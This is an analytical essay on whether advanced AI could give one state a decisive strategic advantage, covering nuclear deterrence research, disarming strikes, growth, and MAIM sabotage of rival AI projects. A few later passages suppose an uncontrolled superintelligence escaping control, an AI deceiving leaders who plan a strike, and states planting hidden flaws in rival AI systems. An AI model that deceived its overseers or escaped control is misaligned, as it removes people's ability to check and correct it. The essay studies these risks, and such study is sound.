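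The expectation of a reply may deter a first hostile act, but once one side has committed it, reciprocity prolongs the quarrel. Suppose each side returns 80 per cent of the hostility it receives. An opening act scored at 10 points then leads to a reply of 8, then one of 6.4, and eventually a total of 50. If each side returned half, the total would be 20, and if each returned everything, the exchange would never end.

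### Nuclear weapons and war

The claim that nuclear weapons prevent war is hard to test because there have been very few nuclear powers. Robert Rauchhaus tested it in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), using data on pairs of states from the late nineteenth century to 2000. He found that war was much less likely when both states had nuclear weapons, though smaller clashes were more common. War was more likely when only one state had them.

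Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller disputed this in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). They pointed out that the earlier results implied, implausibly, that two nuclear powers were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Standard statistical models can produce such figures when an outcome almost never happens in one group. With more suitable methods, Bell and Miller found no significant difference in the risk of war between nuclear pairs and others.

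That does not show that nuclear weapons have no effect. Suppose there had been 500 pair-years (one pair of nuclear powers for one year), each with a 1-in-500 chance of war. Even if the weapons did nothing, there would have been a 37 per cent chance of no war. With so few cases, a real effect can look the same as no effect. The estimates also depend heavily on single wars, such as the one India and Pakistan fought over Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

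Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, though not more war, in pairs of states where only one had nuclear weapons. They think this is because states expand their interests after they acquire the bomb. Patell and Guest worry that AI could have the same effect.

The other dispute is about whether a larger arsenal helps a state get its way. Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) examined 52 observations from 20 crises between nuclear powers and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to achieve its aims. But several observations come from the same crisis, so they provide less independent evidence than 52 separate crises would. A state with more warheads also often has other advantages, which could explain its success.

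Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached the opposite conclusion in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017). They looked at just over 200 threats intended to make another state give something up or change its behaviour. Threats by nuclear states worked about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for other states. They argue that nuclear weapons help a state defend what it has but do little to help it take what it wants, because few people believe that a state would use them for a modest gain.

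The raw comparison may also be biased, because targets that were easily frightened may have given way before anyone openly threatened them, leaving only the stubborn ones in the data. Kroenig's data on crises include cases of successful defence, while Sechser and Fuhrmann's data on threats do not, so both results could be partly right. Neither result suggests that a larger arsenal has let one nuclear power dictate terms to another.

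### The missing case

None of these datasets contains a great power that gained a decisive advantage over nuclear-armed rivals. The nearest cases are pairs in which only one side had nuclear weapons, such as the United States and Iraq. Even then, the stronger state had to consider Russia, China, its allies and its trading partners.

More data of the same kind would not solve this, because each estimate comes from cases in which one restraint was weak and others still worked. A country with little foreign trade still feared retaliation, for example, and one that broke its promises still needed allies. If AI weakened several restraints together, the effect could be much larger than the sum of the separate estimates, or it could be small because leaders had little wish to attack anyway. Statistics on past disputes cannot show which of these is right, or whether such an advantage is achievable.

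## Technical assessments: could AI give one state a decisive advantage?

To assess whether AI could give the leading state a decisive strategic advantage, engineers and strategists list the tasks it would have to complete to disarm its rival and ask whether AI would make each one feasible.

### What a disarming strike requires

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that a state could escape retaliation by destroying its rival's weapons, cutting the links between those weapons and the leaders who control them, or shooting down whatever the rival launched. An attacker would probably have to combine these methods, since none is likely to work perfectly.

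Missile silos do not move, so an attacker knows where they are, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit, and its crew may fire before the attack arrives. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive by hiding, and bombers can take off or scatter to other airfields. The attacker has to hit everything at nearly the same moment, because the first explosions would warn the remaining forces.

Even a small chance of missing each target adds up across many targets. Suppose the defender has 5 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers on the road, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only a 28 per cent chance of destroying all 105. In practice they might not be independent, because the same sensor might find all the submarines, or the same trick might hide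 them all.

*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview summary, argues that even a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would leave enough warheads to do vast damage. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in early 2025 that Russia had about 1,700 deployed warheads and China about 600 in all, most of them in storage. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes the United States, China and Russia as all upgrading their forces and seeking to deploy more weapons, so those estimates are probably now too low.

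The table shows how much of each arsenal would survive and how much would get past American missile defences. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* puts these defences at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. The calculation spreads the interceptors evenly and ignores decoys, so it overstates how effective the defences would be.

| Share of warheads destroyed | Chinese warheads left | Expected to get through | Russian warheads left | Expected to get through |
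|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 10 | 85 | 61 |
| 98% | 12 | 0.7 | 34 | 13 |
| 99% | 6 | almost none | 17 | 2 |

In an attack on China, destroying 98 per cent of the warheads instead of 95 could reduce the attacker's losses from perhaps ten cities to possibly none. A technology that improved an attack only slightly could therefore matter a great deal. But many warheads are carried together, so they would survive or be destroyed in groups. A Russian Borei-class submarine can carry 16 missiles with up to six warheads each, so one missed submarine could carry more than the 85 warheads in the first row.

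Strategists disagree about how much of a nuclear arsenal must survive a first strike to deter the attacker. Winter-Levy says most academics see little point in destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal if the other 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. Technical assessments cannot settle how much loss is acceptable, because that is a political judgement.

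Patell and Guest cite an unpublished manuscript by Coates for a test based on expected harm. The attacker must reduce the damage it expects from retaliation to below what its leaders would consider unacceptably disastrous. By that measure, a one-in-ten chance that 30 warheads get through is as bad as the certainty that three will. Because this test would be hard to meet, Coates doubts that AI could give one state a decisive advantage.

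### The case that AI could do it

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner relies on quantity as well as better sensors, and imagines robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which the defenders stopped about 99 per cent of some 300 weapons, as a sign of what better technology can do. But many of those weapons were slow drones, and all carried conventional explosives. If 1 per cent of Russia's deployed warheads got through, 17 nuclear weapons would explode.

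Pimpale makes a more detailed argument in AI Frontiers. He accepts that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today, but thinks the main obstacle is money. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of defeating it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but only for the country that leads in AI.

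To show how, he examines the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 per cent. Nearly all the money in these two categories pays for office work that AI might do. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent covers production and launches, including materials, physical labour and more engineering.

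These accounts do not by themselves support a tenfold cut. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would still be a third to a half of what they are now. For the total to fall to a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale answers that the price of parts also includes a lot of office work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. This argument is plausible for specialised parts made in small numbers, but much less so for fuel or metal.

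Pimpale's interceptor example also assumes a larger price cut than he predicts. A tenfold cut would lower the interceptor's price from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile's, but his example uses $100,000, which is a hundredfold cut. If each interceptor hits 55 per cent of the time, a defender would need about four for a 95 per cent chance of stopping one warhead. Even at $1 million each, defence would then cost four times as much as attack, though a much richer country might still pay that.

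Pimpale thinks cheap hardware would let the leader afford several enormous projects at once. Radar satellites would track mobile launchers and look for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface. Laser satellites would search for submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones would then follow each one. The longer version of his argument adds about 100,000 interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived.

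In that version, an attack is most likely to succeed on an ordinary day in peacetime, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons, bombers are at their usual airfields, and only a few submarines are left to find. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while the defender's leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a reply. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which Pimpale estimates might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. If so, moral objections would restrain the attacker less.

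A surprise attack depends on the defender not being alarmed, but 100,000 interceptors in orbit would alarm any rival. A rival that saw them going up could send more submarines to sea and disperse its launchers, removing the conditions that made a peacetime attack attractive. Pimpale recognises this problem and suggests that the leader might disguise weapons in orbit as something harmless, such as data centres, or build openly and hope that the rival gives in without a fight.

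### Why a large lead might not be enough

Fearon makes the opposite case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He complains that people often credit future AI with any ability the laws of physics allow, which makes sensible policy discussion impossible. He asks instead what even a superintelligence would struggle to do. For instance, if a general chose the route of an attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI could know the result before the general gave the order.

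Fearon also doubts that leaders could reliably estimate a disarming strike's chance of success, because nobody can test one. Thousands of machines and people would have to perform correctly the first time, and even an AI's simulations would rest on untested assumptions.

Suppose an AI system estimates that a strike has a 99 per cent chance of success, but the president thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the system has misjudged the problem. If it has, the strike has only a 50 per cent chance of success. The overall chance of success is then 89 per cent. Improving the weapons would not help much, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the system is wrong.

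Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a stronger claim in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). According to Fearon, Geist argues that parts of the search for hidden weapons may be beyond any computer. The difficulty is sensor fusion, which means combining readings from many instruments and working out which of them come from the same object. If three sensors each detect 10 objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match up the readings. With 20 objects, the number has 37 digits. Each decoy increases the number of possible matches, and the defender can use AI to design better decoys.

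Computers often find good approximate answers to problems they cannot solve exactly, so Geist's argument does not rule out a large improvement in tracking. Winter-Levy also hesitates to go as far as Geist. But an approximate answer is less useful to an attacker who must find every submarine.

The defender can add to the confusion even without advanced AI. The table lists ways AI might help an attacker alongside responses suggested by Fearon and by Winter-Levy and Lalwani.

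| The attacker's task | How AI might help | What the defender could do |
|---|---|---|
| Find submarines | Combine faint traces of sound, magnetism and surface wakes | Jam sensors, play recordings of submarines, patrol in guarded home waters or even large lakes |
| Find mobile launchers | Search satellite pictures and radio signals faster than people can | Build decoys, hang netting over roads, drive faster, disable satellites in a crisis |
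| Cut command links | Find software flaws and delay launch orders | Disconnect systems from outside networks, keep varied backups, give commanders orders in advance |
| Stop surviving missiles | Tell warheads from decoys and design cheaper interceptors | Add decoys, use missiles that change course, deliver bombs by other means |

Seawater blocks radar and most other signals, so navies rely mainly on sound to find submarines, but the ocean distorts sound and background noise masks it. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country no longer exists.

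Even a perfect missile shield might not rule out retaliation. Fearon suggests that a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance, perhaps along drug-smuggling routes, and hide them there. It could also send them into ports on underwater drones. An AI that searched every shipment might prevent this, but its owner could never be sure it had found every device.

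In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) add that nuclear weapons are simple. The first bombs contained no computers, and missiles can run on electronics like those of the 1950s. An AI cannot hack a weapon that is not connected to a network, although it might attack the systems that carry launch orders.

Cyberattacks could make governments more cautious or leave them overconfident. Fearon thinks governments would hesitate to start anything complicated if they were unsure whether an enemy had got into their systems. Rendall and colleagues worry that a government unaware it has been hacked could enter a confrontation believing its forces will work. Fearon's effect depends on leaders suspecting a breach, so warnings about such attacks could make them more cautious even when no one can find the intruder.

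### Whether countermeasures would arrive in time

Much of the disagreement is about timing. A defender has to notice the threat and finish a countermeasure before the attacker's new system works. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to build what it needed for a disarming strike. If it took three years and the rival noticed after one, decoys and netting that take six months to prepare would be ready 18 months early, while a new class of submarine that took 11 years would be nine years late.

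*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) warns that it might be impossible to stay ahead of an opponent whose science was moving much faster. The paper, written for Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States designs nuclear weapons, points out that American shipyards began the first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade.

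In their code-breaking example, half a dozen specialists might cost about $1 million a year and produce one promising idea. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars, so a government could afford to try a huge number of unlikely ideas. This works because a computer can quickly check whether a code is broken. There is no such test for a plan to sink every enemy submarine, so AI could produce thousands of plans without showing which one would succeed.

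Generous and colleagues recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They concede that this could start a dangerous arms race.

Winter-Levy identifies a case in which the defender might never start to respond, because it would not see the threat developing. A government could use better AI to analyse satellite pictures and intercepted signals it was already collecting. Rivals cannot see software improve the way they can see rockets launching thousands of satellites. This seems to me the most worrying technical route, because it needs the least construction. The attacker would still have to destroy what it had found, and armed forces usually take much longer to adopt a new technique than engineers take to invent it.

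Pimpale also argues that the leader could defeat each countermeasure faster than the rival could invent another. This is convincing for a contest between, say, a new warhead and a new interceptor, but less so for netting, decoys and changed routines, because the defender only has to leave some doubt and the attacker has to remove almost all of it.

The responses a state can adopt most quickly are often the most dangerous. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and letting junior officers fire nuclear weapons makes a mistaken launch more likely. Goldstein and Salib imagine arsenals that would launch automatically unless leaders kept sending a code to stop them, and a weak state that threatens to cause a nuclear winter by exploding a hidden stockpile on its own soil. That threat might not be believable, because in most models nuclear winter is caused by soot from burning cities. Such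 measures could preserve deterrence but make an accidental war more likely.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A state might become far richer than its rivals instead of trying to disarm them. Aschenbrenner thinks AI and robots could raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year. If two economies started at the same size, and one grew at 30 per cent a year while the other grew at 3, the first would be about ten times as large as the second after a decade.

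Fearon explains why this would not remove a nuclear deterrent. Before 1945, a richer state could buy a larger army, defeat its enemy's forces and occupy its land. A nuclear-armed state can destroy its attacker's cities even while its own army is losing. Fearon compares the older kind of war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The side that cares more about the outcome may win.

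North Korea is the usual example of a poor state deterring much richer ones. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic output, according to Winter-Levy, but cannot make it give up its weapons. A tenfold advantage from AI would be small by comparison. The example slightly exaggerates the effect of nuclear weapons, because North Korea could also do terrible damage to Seoul with conventional missiles. Still, greater wealth would protect the leading state from retaliation only if it could buy the ability to carry out a disarming strike or nearly perfect defenses, and both face the obstacles already described.

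Even if nuclear deterrence held, wealth and better weapons could gain a state a great deal. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term "subnuclear dominance" for the power to subdue rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence. Goldstein and Salib expect that a state with this power would start more proxy wars and win them. If China led in AI, for example, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but probably could not stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea by threatening nuclear war.

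A fast-growing leader might also stop needing its rivals' goods or customers, which would weaken trade as a restraint. No country currently makes everything that advanced AI requires. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets for motors and missiles. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

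Rapid growth would at first make the leader more dependent on such suppliers, because it would need more metal and chips. AI might later find substitutes. Generous and colleagues note that AI has already identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, and that finding so many would have taken about 160 years at the earlier rate of discovery. But engineers would still have to turn a promising compound into a working magnet and then build factories to make it. New mines often take more than a decade to open.

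A state can more easily stop depending on its rivals than become self-sufficient. The United States could replace Chinese rare earths with supplies from its allies, keep buying chip-making machines from the Netherlands, and stockpile enough material for a short war. Trade with China might therefore stop restraining the United States years before the country could make everything it needs at home, though Taiwan's chip factories would remain within easy reach of Chinese missiles.

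The country with the best AI might not have the best factories. Aschenbrenner points out that China added roughly as much electricity-generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. *Against racing to AGI* cites research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that AI would quickly produce military dominance, because military strength depends largely on having large numbers of the most important weapons. If robots remain much less capable than software, the country leading in AI might produce excellent designs that it could not build fast enough.

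### How large a lead, and who controls it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Delaney, think the size of the gap between rivals' AI capabilities may matter more than any threshold. If progress is fairly smooth, AI at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Aschenbrenner thinks the lead needed for a decisive advantage could shrink from years to months in an intelligence explosion.

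To gain a decisive advantage, a state must keep its AI lead long enough to turn it into weapons. If building the weapons takes three years and the rival's AI is one year behind, then for the last two of those years the rival will have AI as good as the leader had at the start. It could use that time to design countermeasures or copy the leader's weapons. The leader would need either a lead of several years or AI so capable that it cut the building time to months.

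Theft could erase much of a lead in software. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level can withstand a powerful state's most determined efforts. They put today's AI companies at level two or three. Rivals can also train their own models on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Copying is usually cheaper than making the original discovery.

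A thief who took the leader's model would still need enough chips to run it, and would not get the leader's satellites or factories. Better security might also widen the gap between countries. Pimpale suspects that no AI company gets far ahead of the others partly because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them, which governments could prevent. The risk of theft therefore casts doubt on a lasting lead in software, but less on a lead in hardware built before the theft.

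A state could use any such lead only if it controlled its own AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that advanced systems will probably have goals of their own, which may make seeking a decisive advantage an unsound strategy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that an intelligence explosion, the most likely source of a big lead, would leave developers the least time to make the system safe.

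Suppose, with invented figures, that a cautious project has a 20 per cent chance of gaining a decisive lead and a 95 per cent chance of keeping control of its AI if it does. Its chance of a usable advantage is 19 per cent. A reckless project has a 60 per cent chance of gaining the lead and a 60 per cent chance of keeping control if it does, which gives it a 36 per cent chance of a usable advantage. But it also has a 24 per cent chance of creating an extremely powerful AI that nobody controls, compared with 1 per cent for the cautious project.

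Control over AI matters even more for a disarming strike, because leaders would have to rely on AI both to plan the strike and to estimate whether it would work. Without a real test, they might not be able to tell a mistake from a deception. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped control might end up ruling states. Rivals would then have no government to bargain with or threaten.

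## Expert assessments: would rivals sabotage or attack first?

Pimpale thinks that even a country with a large lead in AI would need two to five years to build the capabilities for a disarming strike. A rival that noticed would have that long to sabotage the leader's computers or bomb its data centres. Either would be easier before the leader had a decisive strategic advantage.

Several specialists have assessed how likely governments are to sabotage or attack a rival to stop it from building superintelligence. Their answers are judgements without a base rate, because no state is known to have attacked another for this purpose. The nearest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites in June 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. In 1969, five years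 after China's first nuclear test, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union never attacked them.

### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a worried rival to escalate in steps. It would first spy on the leading project, then covertly sabotage it, for example by corrupting a training run so that the failure looked like an ordinary fault. If that did too little, the rival could openly launch cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, and finally strike the data centres with missiles. Its main aim would be to stop what the three call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research largely by themselves.

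*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that, because sabotage is relatively easy, the leading AI powers already face mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. Governments do have the means, since the largest AI projects depend on a few enormous buildings full of delicate equipment. It is much less clear whether they would be willing to use them, and most of the criticism concerns this question.

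MAIM is attractive because the threat of sabotage could restrain even a state that expected to escape every other restraint once its project was finished. Disapproval, lost trade and retaliation punish a state after it has acted, which may be too late if the act has made it invulnerable. Sabotage would come earlier, while the leading state can still be hurt.

However, sabotage is a weaker deterrent than nuclear retaliation. Nuclear retaliation would leave an attacker far worse off than if it had not attacked, while sabotage mostly reduces a project's chance of success. Suppose a project uses resources worth 10 points, would be worth 100 if it succeeded and has a 60 per cent chance of success. If sabotage cut that chance to 20 per cent, the project would still be worth starting. The threat deters only if it would push the chance below 10 per cent, or below 1 per cent if the leaders valued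 success at 1,000 points. The belief that a project would bring a decisive advantage therefore gives rivals more reason to sabotage it and makes its owner harder to deter.

### Four objections

Critics at three research organisations responded in 2025. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr wrote for RAND. David Abecassis wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the danger of losing control of AI. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja later answered the critics. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the arguments on both sides and adds some new ones.

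AI development has no clear red line because it is gradual, whereas a nuclear attack is a single, unmistakable event. The leading country could add a little computing power at a time and never give its rival an obvious moment to act. If the rival tolerated any increase of up to 10 per cent, a leading country that added 10 per cent every month would more than triple its computing power in a year.

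Defenders of MAIM reply that an uncertain threat can still deter, and that the early steps of escalation would show the leading state what its rivals won't tolerate. In their view, a cyberattack on one training run would serve as a warning and leave time to negotiate before the conflict escalated further. This works only if the leading state knows that it was attacked, by whom and why. Sabotage that looks like an ordinary fault avoids a confrontation but gives no warning.

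Abecassis thinks MAIM needs fixing, and would set a red line early enough for rivals to respond before recursive self-improvement outpaces them. But the earlier the line, the less dangerous a project looks on reaching it, and few presidents would risk a war over a system that could not yet do much harm.

Rivals also have to notice AI progress in time to sabotage it or attack first. Delaney points out that very fast progress might take China by surprise, while very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive advantage. Progress over months or years would probably leave China time to respond, unless a sudden breakthrough in algorithms disrupted the trend. But spies can more easily report what a laboratory is doing than predict what its work will lead to.

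The reply is that American AI companies probably cannot keep Chinese intelligence out. That may well be true, but MAIM would then depend on bad security. Delaney accepts this and suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not pursue the highest level of computer security. A laboratory open enough to reassure China would also be easier for China, or anyone else, to steal from.

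The leader in an AI race could protect its project by moving its computers underground or spreading training over many sites. Even a successful attack might not delay the project much. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. An AI project with an 18-month lead that lost six months to an attack would still be a year ahead.

Defenders answer that AI computing is still concentrated in a few places, and that the time and money spent protecting it would help the rival catch up. China might also plant hidden flaws in American AI systems, or merely claim to have done so. That could be surprisingly effective, because a government needs to trust an AI system before using it to plan a disarming strike, and it could hardly prove that the system had no hidden flaws.

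Delaney also mentions a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics across the country and set AI back by years. This does little to help the case for MAIM, because if China had to explode nuclear weapons over America to make sabotage work, it would lose the benefit of a threat short of nuclear war.

Sabotaging a data centre might look like the start of a wider war, because data centres also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces. The country ahead in AI could make sabotage even more dangerous by promising severe retaliation in advance. Defenders of MAIM reply that a rival would start with cyberattacks, which governments already tolerate. But a reader commenting on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post arguing for MAIM, noted that national security officials have explicitly accepted responding to some cyberattacks with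 physical attacks. Even sabotage that began with cyberattacks could therefore lead to bombing.

The leader might also not take the threat seriously. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, and American officials might assume it was bluffing again. China would then have to carry out the threat to make it believable.

The last two objections are hard to answer together, because MAIM requires sabotage that is severe enough to stop a well-protected project but mild enough to avoid a war. Which kinds of sabotage meet both conditions, if any, depends on how strong the leader's defences are and how patient its government is.

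### Delaney's estimate

Delaney puts numbers on the argument, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
2. If so, China's attacks will delay American AI development by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

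Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. Delaney describes this as the chance that MAIM will slow AI by at least six months, but the second claim already includes that delay, so its chance under these definitions is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that China attacks and the United States backs down. That leaves a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, the outcome most likely to lead to war.

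The estimate also leaves out cases where deterrence fully succeeds. If American leaders foresaw the sabotage and so never raced, China would have no reason to attack, and the second claim would be false even though the threat had worked.

Delaney justifies multiplying the percentages by treating the claims as largely independent. Multiplying would be correct even without independence if each percentage assumed that the earlier claims were true. But Delaney also notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard, and the third figure may not account for this. If 60 per cent is instead the chance that the United States is the sort of opponent that backs down, the result depends on how well China can tell which sort it faces. In each row below, China's overall chance of attacking stays at 42 per cent.

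| If China expects to be disempowered, how often it attacks | It attacks and the United States backs down | It attacks and the United States does not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time, whatever the United States would do | 25% | 17% |
| 80% if the United States would back down, 30% if not | 34% | 8% |
| 50% if the United States would back down, 75% if not | 21% | 21% |

The second row describes a China that reads American intentions fairly well. The third could apply if a war over Taiwan had already begun, making China more willing to attack and the United States less willing to back down. With the same starting figures, the chance that China attacks and the United States backs down could range from 14 to 42 per cent.

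The starting figures are uncertain too. Lowering each by ten percentage points reduces the product from 25 per cent to 15, and raising each by ten increases it to 39. The calculation is useful for showing where people disagree, but its result is not a measurement.

### Would anyone start a preventive war?

In the RAND working paper *The risks of preventive attack in the race for advanced artificial intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash judge that the risk of such an attack is low but depends on what leaders believe. Breaking the decision to attack into its parts shows why both judgements are reasonable.

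A leader first has to consider how far the rival's AI would shift the balance of power. If it would make the rival richer but leave nuclear deterrence intact, the leader has little reason to risk a war. Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that Chinese leaders would expect something much worse.

They would also have to expect the shift to last. A government that thinks it can copy the leader's system within a year has good reason to wait. China might hope to do this by stealing the model, although its shortage of computing power could keep it from making full use of what it stole.

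China's response would also depend on what its leaders think the United States intends. They could point to past American attempts at regime change, and they might doubt any American promise for the same reasons that shifts of power are dangerous in general. But if they expected the United States to leave them alone, they might tolerate even a very large shift.

An attack also might not work. Bombs can destroy chips and buildings, but researchers would keep their knowledge, and copies of the model might survive elsewhere. A six-month delay would be much less useful than a ten-year one, unless the attacker could use those months to catch up or reach an agreement.

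Leaders have to weigh what an attack might gain against its risks. A strike on American or Chinese soil could bring nuclear retaliation, a danger Israel did not face when it bombed Iraq's nuclear reactor in 1981.

Finally, leaders would compare an attack with their other options. They could spend more on their own AI, steal the rival's, strengthen their nuclear forces or negotiate. Each of these would harm their country less than war, and they could still attack later if time allowed.

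An attack is attractive only if nearly all these considerations favour it, which is a good reason to expect the risk to be low. But the considerations are not independent, so one change of mind could remove several reasons for caution at once. If a leader became convinced that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world, they would probably also conclude that catching up was impossible, that promises were worthless and that time was short.

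A RAND exercise, Two Moonshots, provides some evidence of this. Predd and colleagues report that participants who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Carrying it out would have meant bypassing the American government's usual procedures, through which officials might discover that the threat was exaggerated. However, the participants were advising an imaginary government, and favouring an aggressive response is very different from starting a war.

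Specialists disagree about whether faster development would make the rivalry more dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could improve strategic stability, while Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition risks disaster.

### The effects of disbelief

Rendall and colleagues argue that if belief in superintelligence encourages attack, disbelief should discourage it. But they are not entirely reassured, because the same disbelief could lead governments to ignore the risk of AI escaping human control.

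Warning governments about AI could backfire. A leader who learned only that superintelligence would be powerful might race to build it or attack a rival who was closer, while one who also believed that nobody could control it would have a reason to stop every project, including the one at home. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably also agree to limit its own in return for an American slowdown. That is plausible if China feared the technology itself, but if it feared only American dominance, it might prefer to delay the United States and continue its own work.

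Belief in a decisive advantage seems more common in Washington than in Beijing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how this belief spread in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, along with the ideas that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly. Delaney says that a larger share of influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

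The evidence about Chinese leaders is thin. *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* describes the prevailing expert view that they are not pursuing AGI, but notes that the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so a document that uses it may be about something much more ordinary. It also notes that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who found little sign of a Chinese AGI effort directed from the top, acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector.

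If this picture is right, the current split in beliefs lowers the danger. The United States has more believers and is ahead, so it has no rival's lead to attack. China is behind, but it is less convinced that it has much to fear. This could change if an obvious intelligence explosion in America quickly changed minds in Beijing, or if China moved ahead and the believers in Washington had to decide whether to attack or wait.

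### American plans for a Chinese lead

Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report examines what a lead for either side would mean and argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. It recommends that the American government hold an exercise to work out when and how it might intervene to stop China from achieving AGI.

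The press gave more attention to one possible intervention, bombing data centers. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes also wrote that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries, and thought that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. At an online event soon afterwards, he said that American agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

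That is a call to prepare for a decision, not to bomb China. Preparation could make war less likely, because officials studying the question might discover how little a strike would achieve. It could also make war more likely, because Chinese analysts can read the same report, and an American exercise on attacking data centres would give China a reason to protect its own and plan attacks in return.

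The report describes a "laggard state" that might sabotage the leader's systems, and Wilkins takes that state to be the United States. The same reasoning applies to China while America is ahead. An American government preparing such an attack would find it hard to insist that a Chinese one would be unthinkable.

### Alternatives to sabotage

People who accept that MAIM might happen can still doubt that governments should encourage it. Delaney compares three outcomes: MAIM produces a negotiated slowdown, MAIM leads to nuclear war, or the United States races without interference. The best outcome depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help researchers make AI safe, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by America.

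In an example with invented values, a future with safe AI is worth 70 points if the two countries share it and 90 if the United States dominates, while losing control of AI is worth 0. If a slowdown raises the chance of safe AI from 50 to 80 per cent, it is worth 56 points, compared with 45 for an American race. If a nuclear war is worth minus 100 points, about a 7 per cent chance that MAIM would cause one would cancel its advantage over racing. Someone who thought safe AI almost impossible without a slowdown would accept a much higher risk of war.

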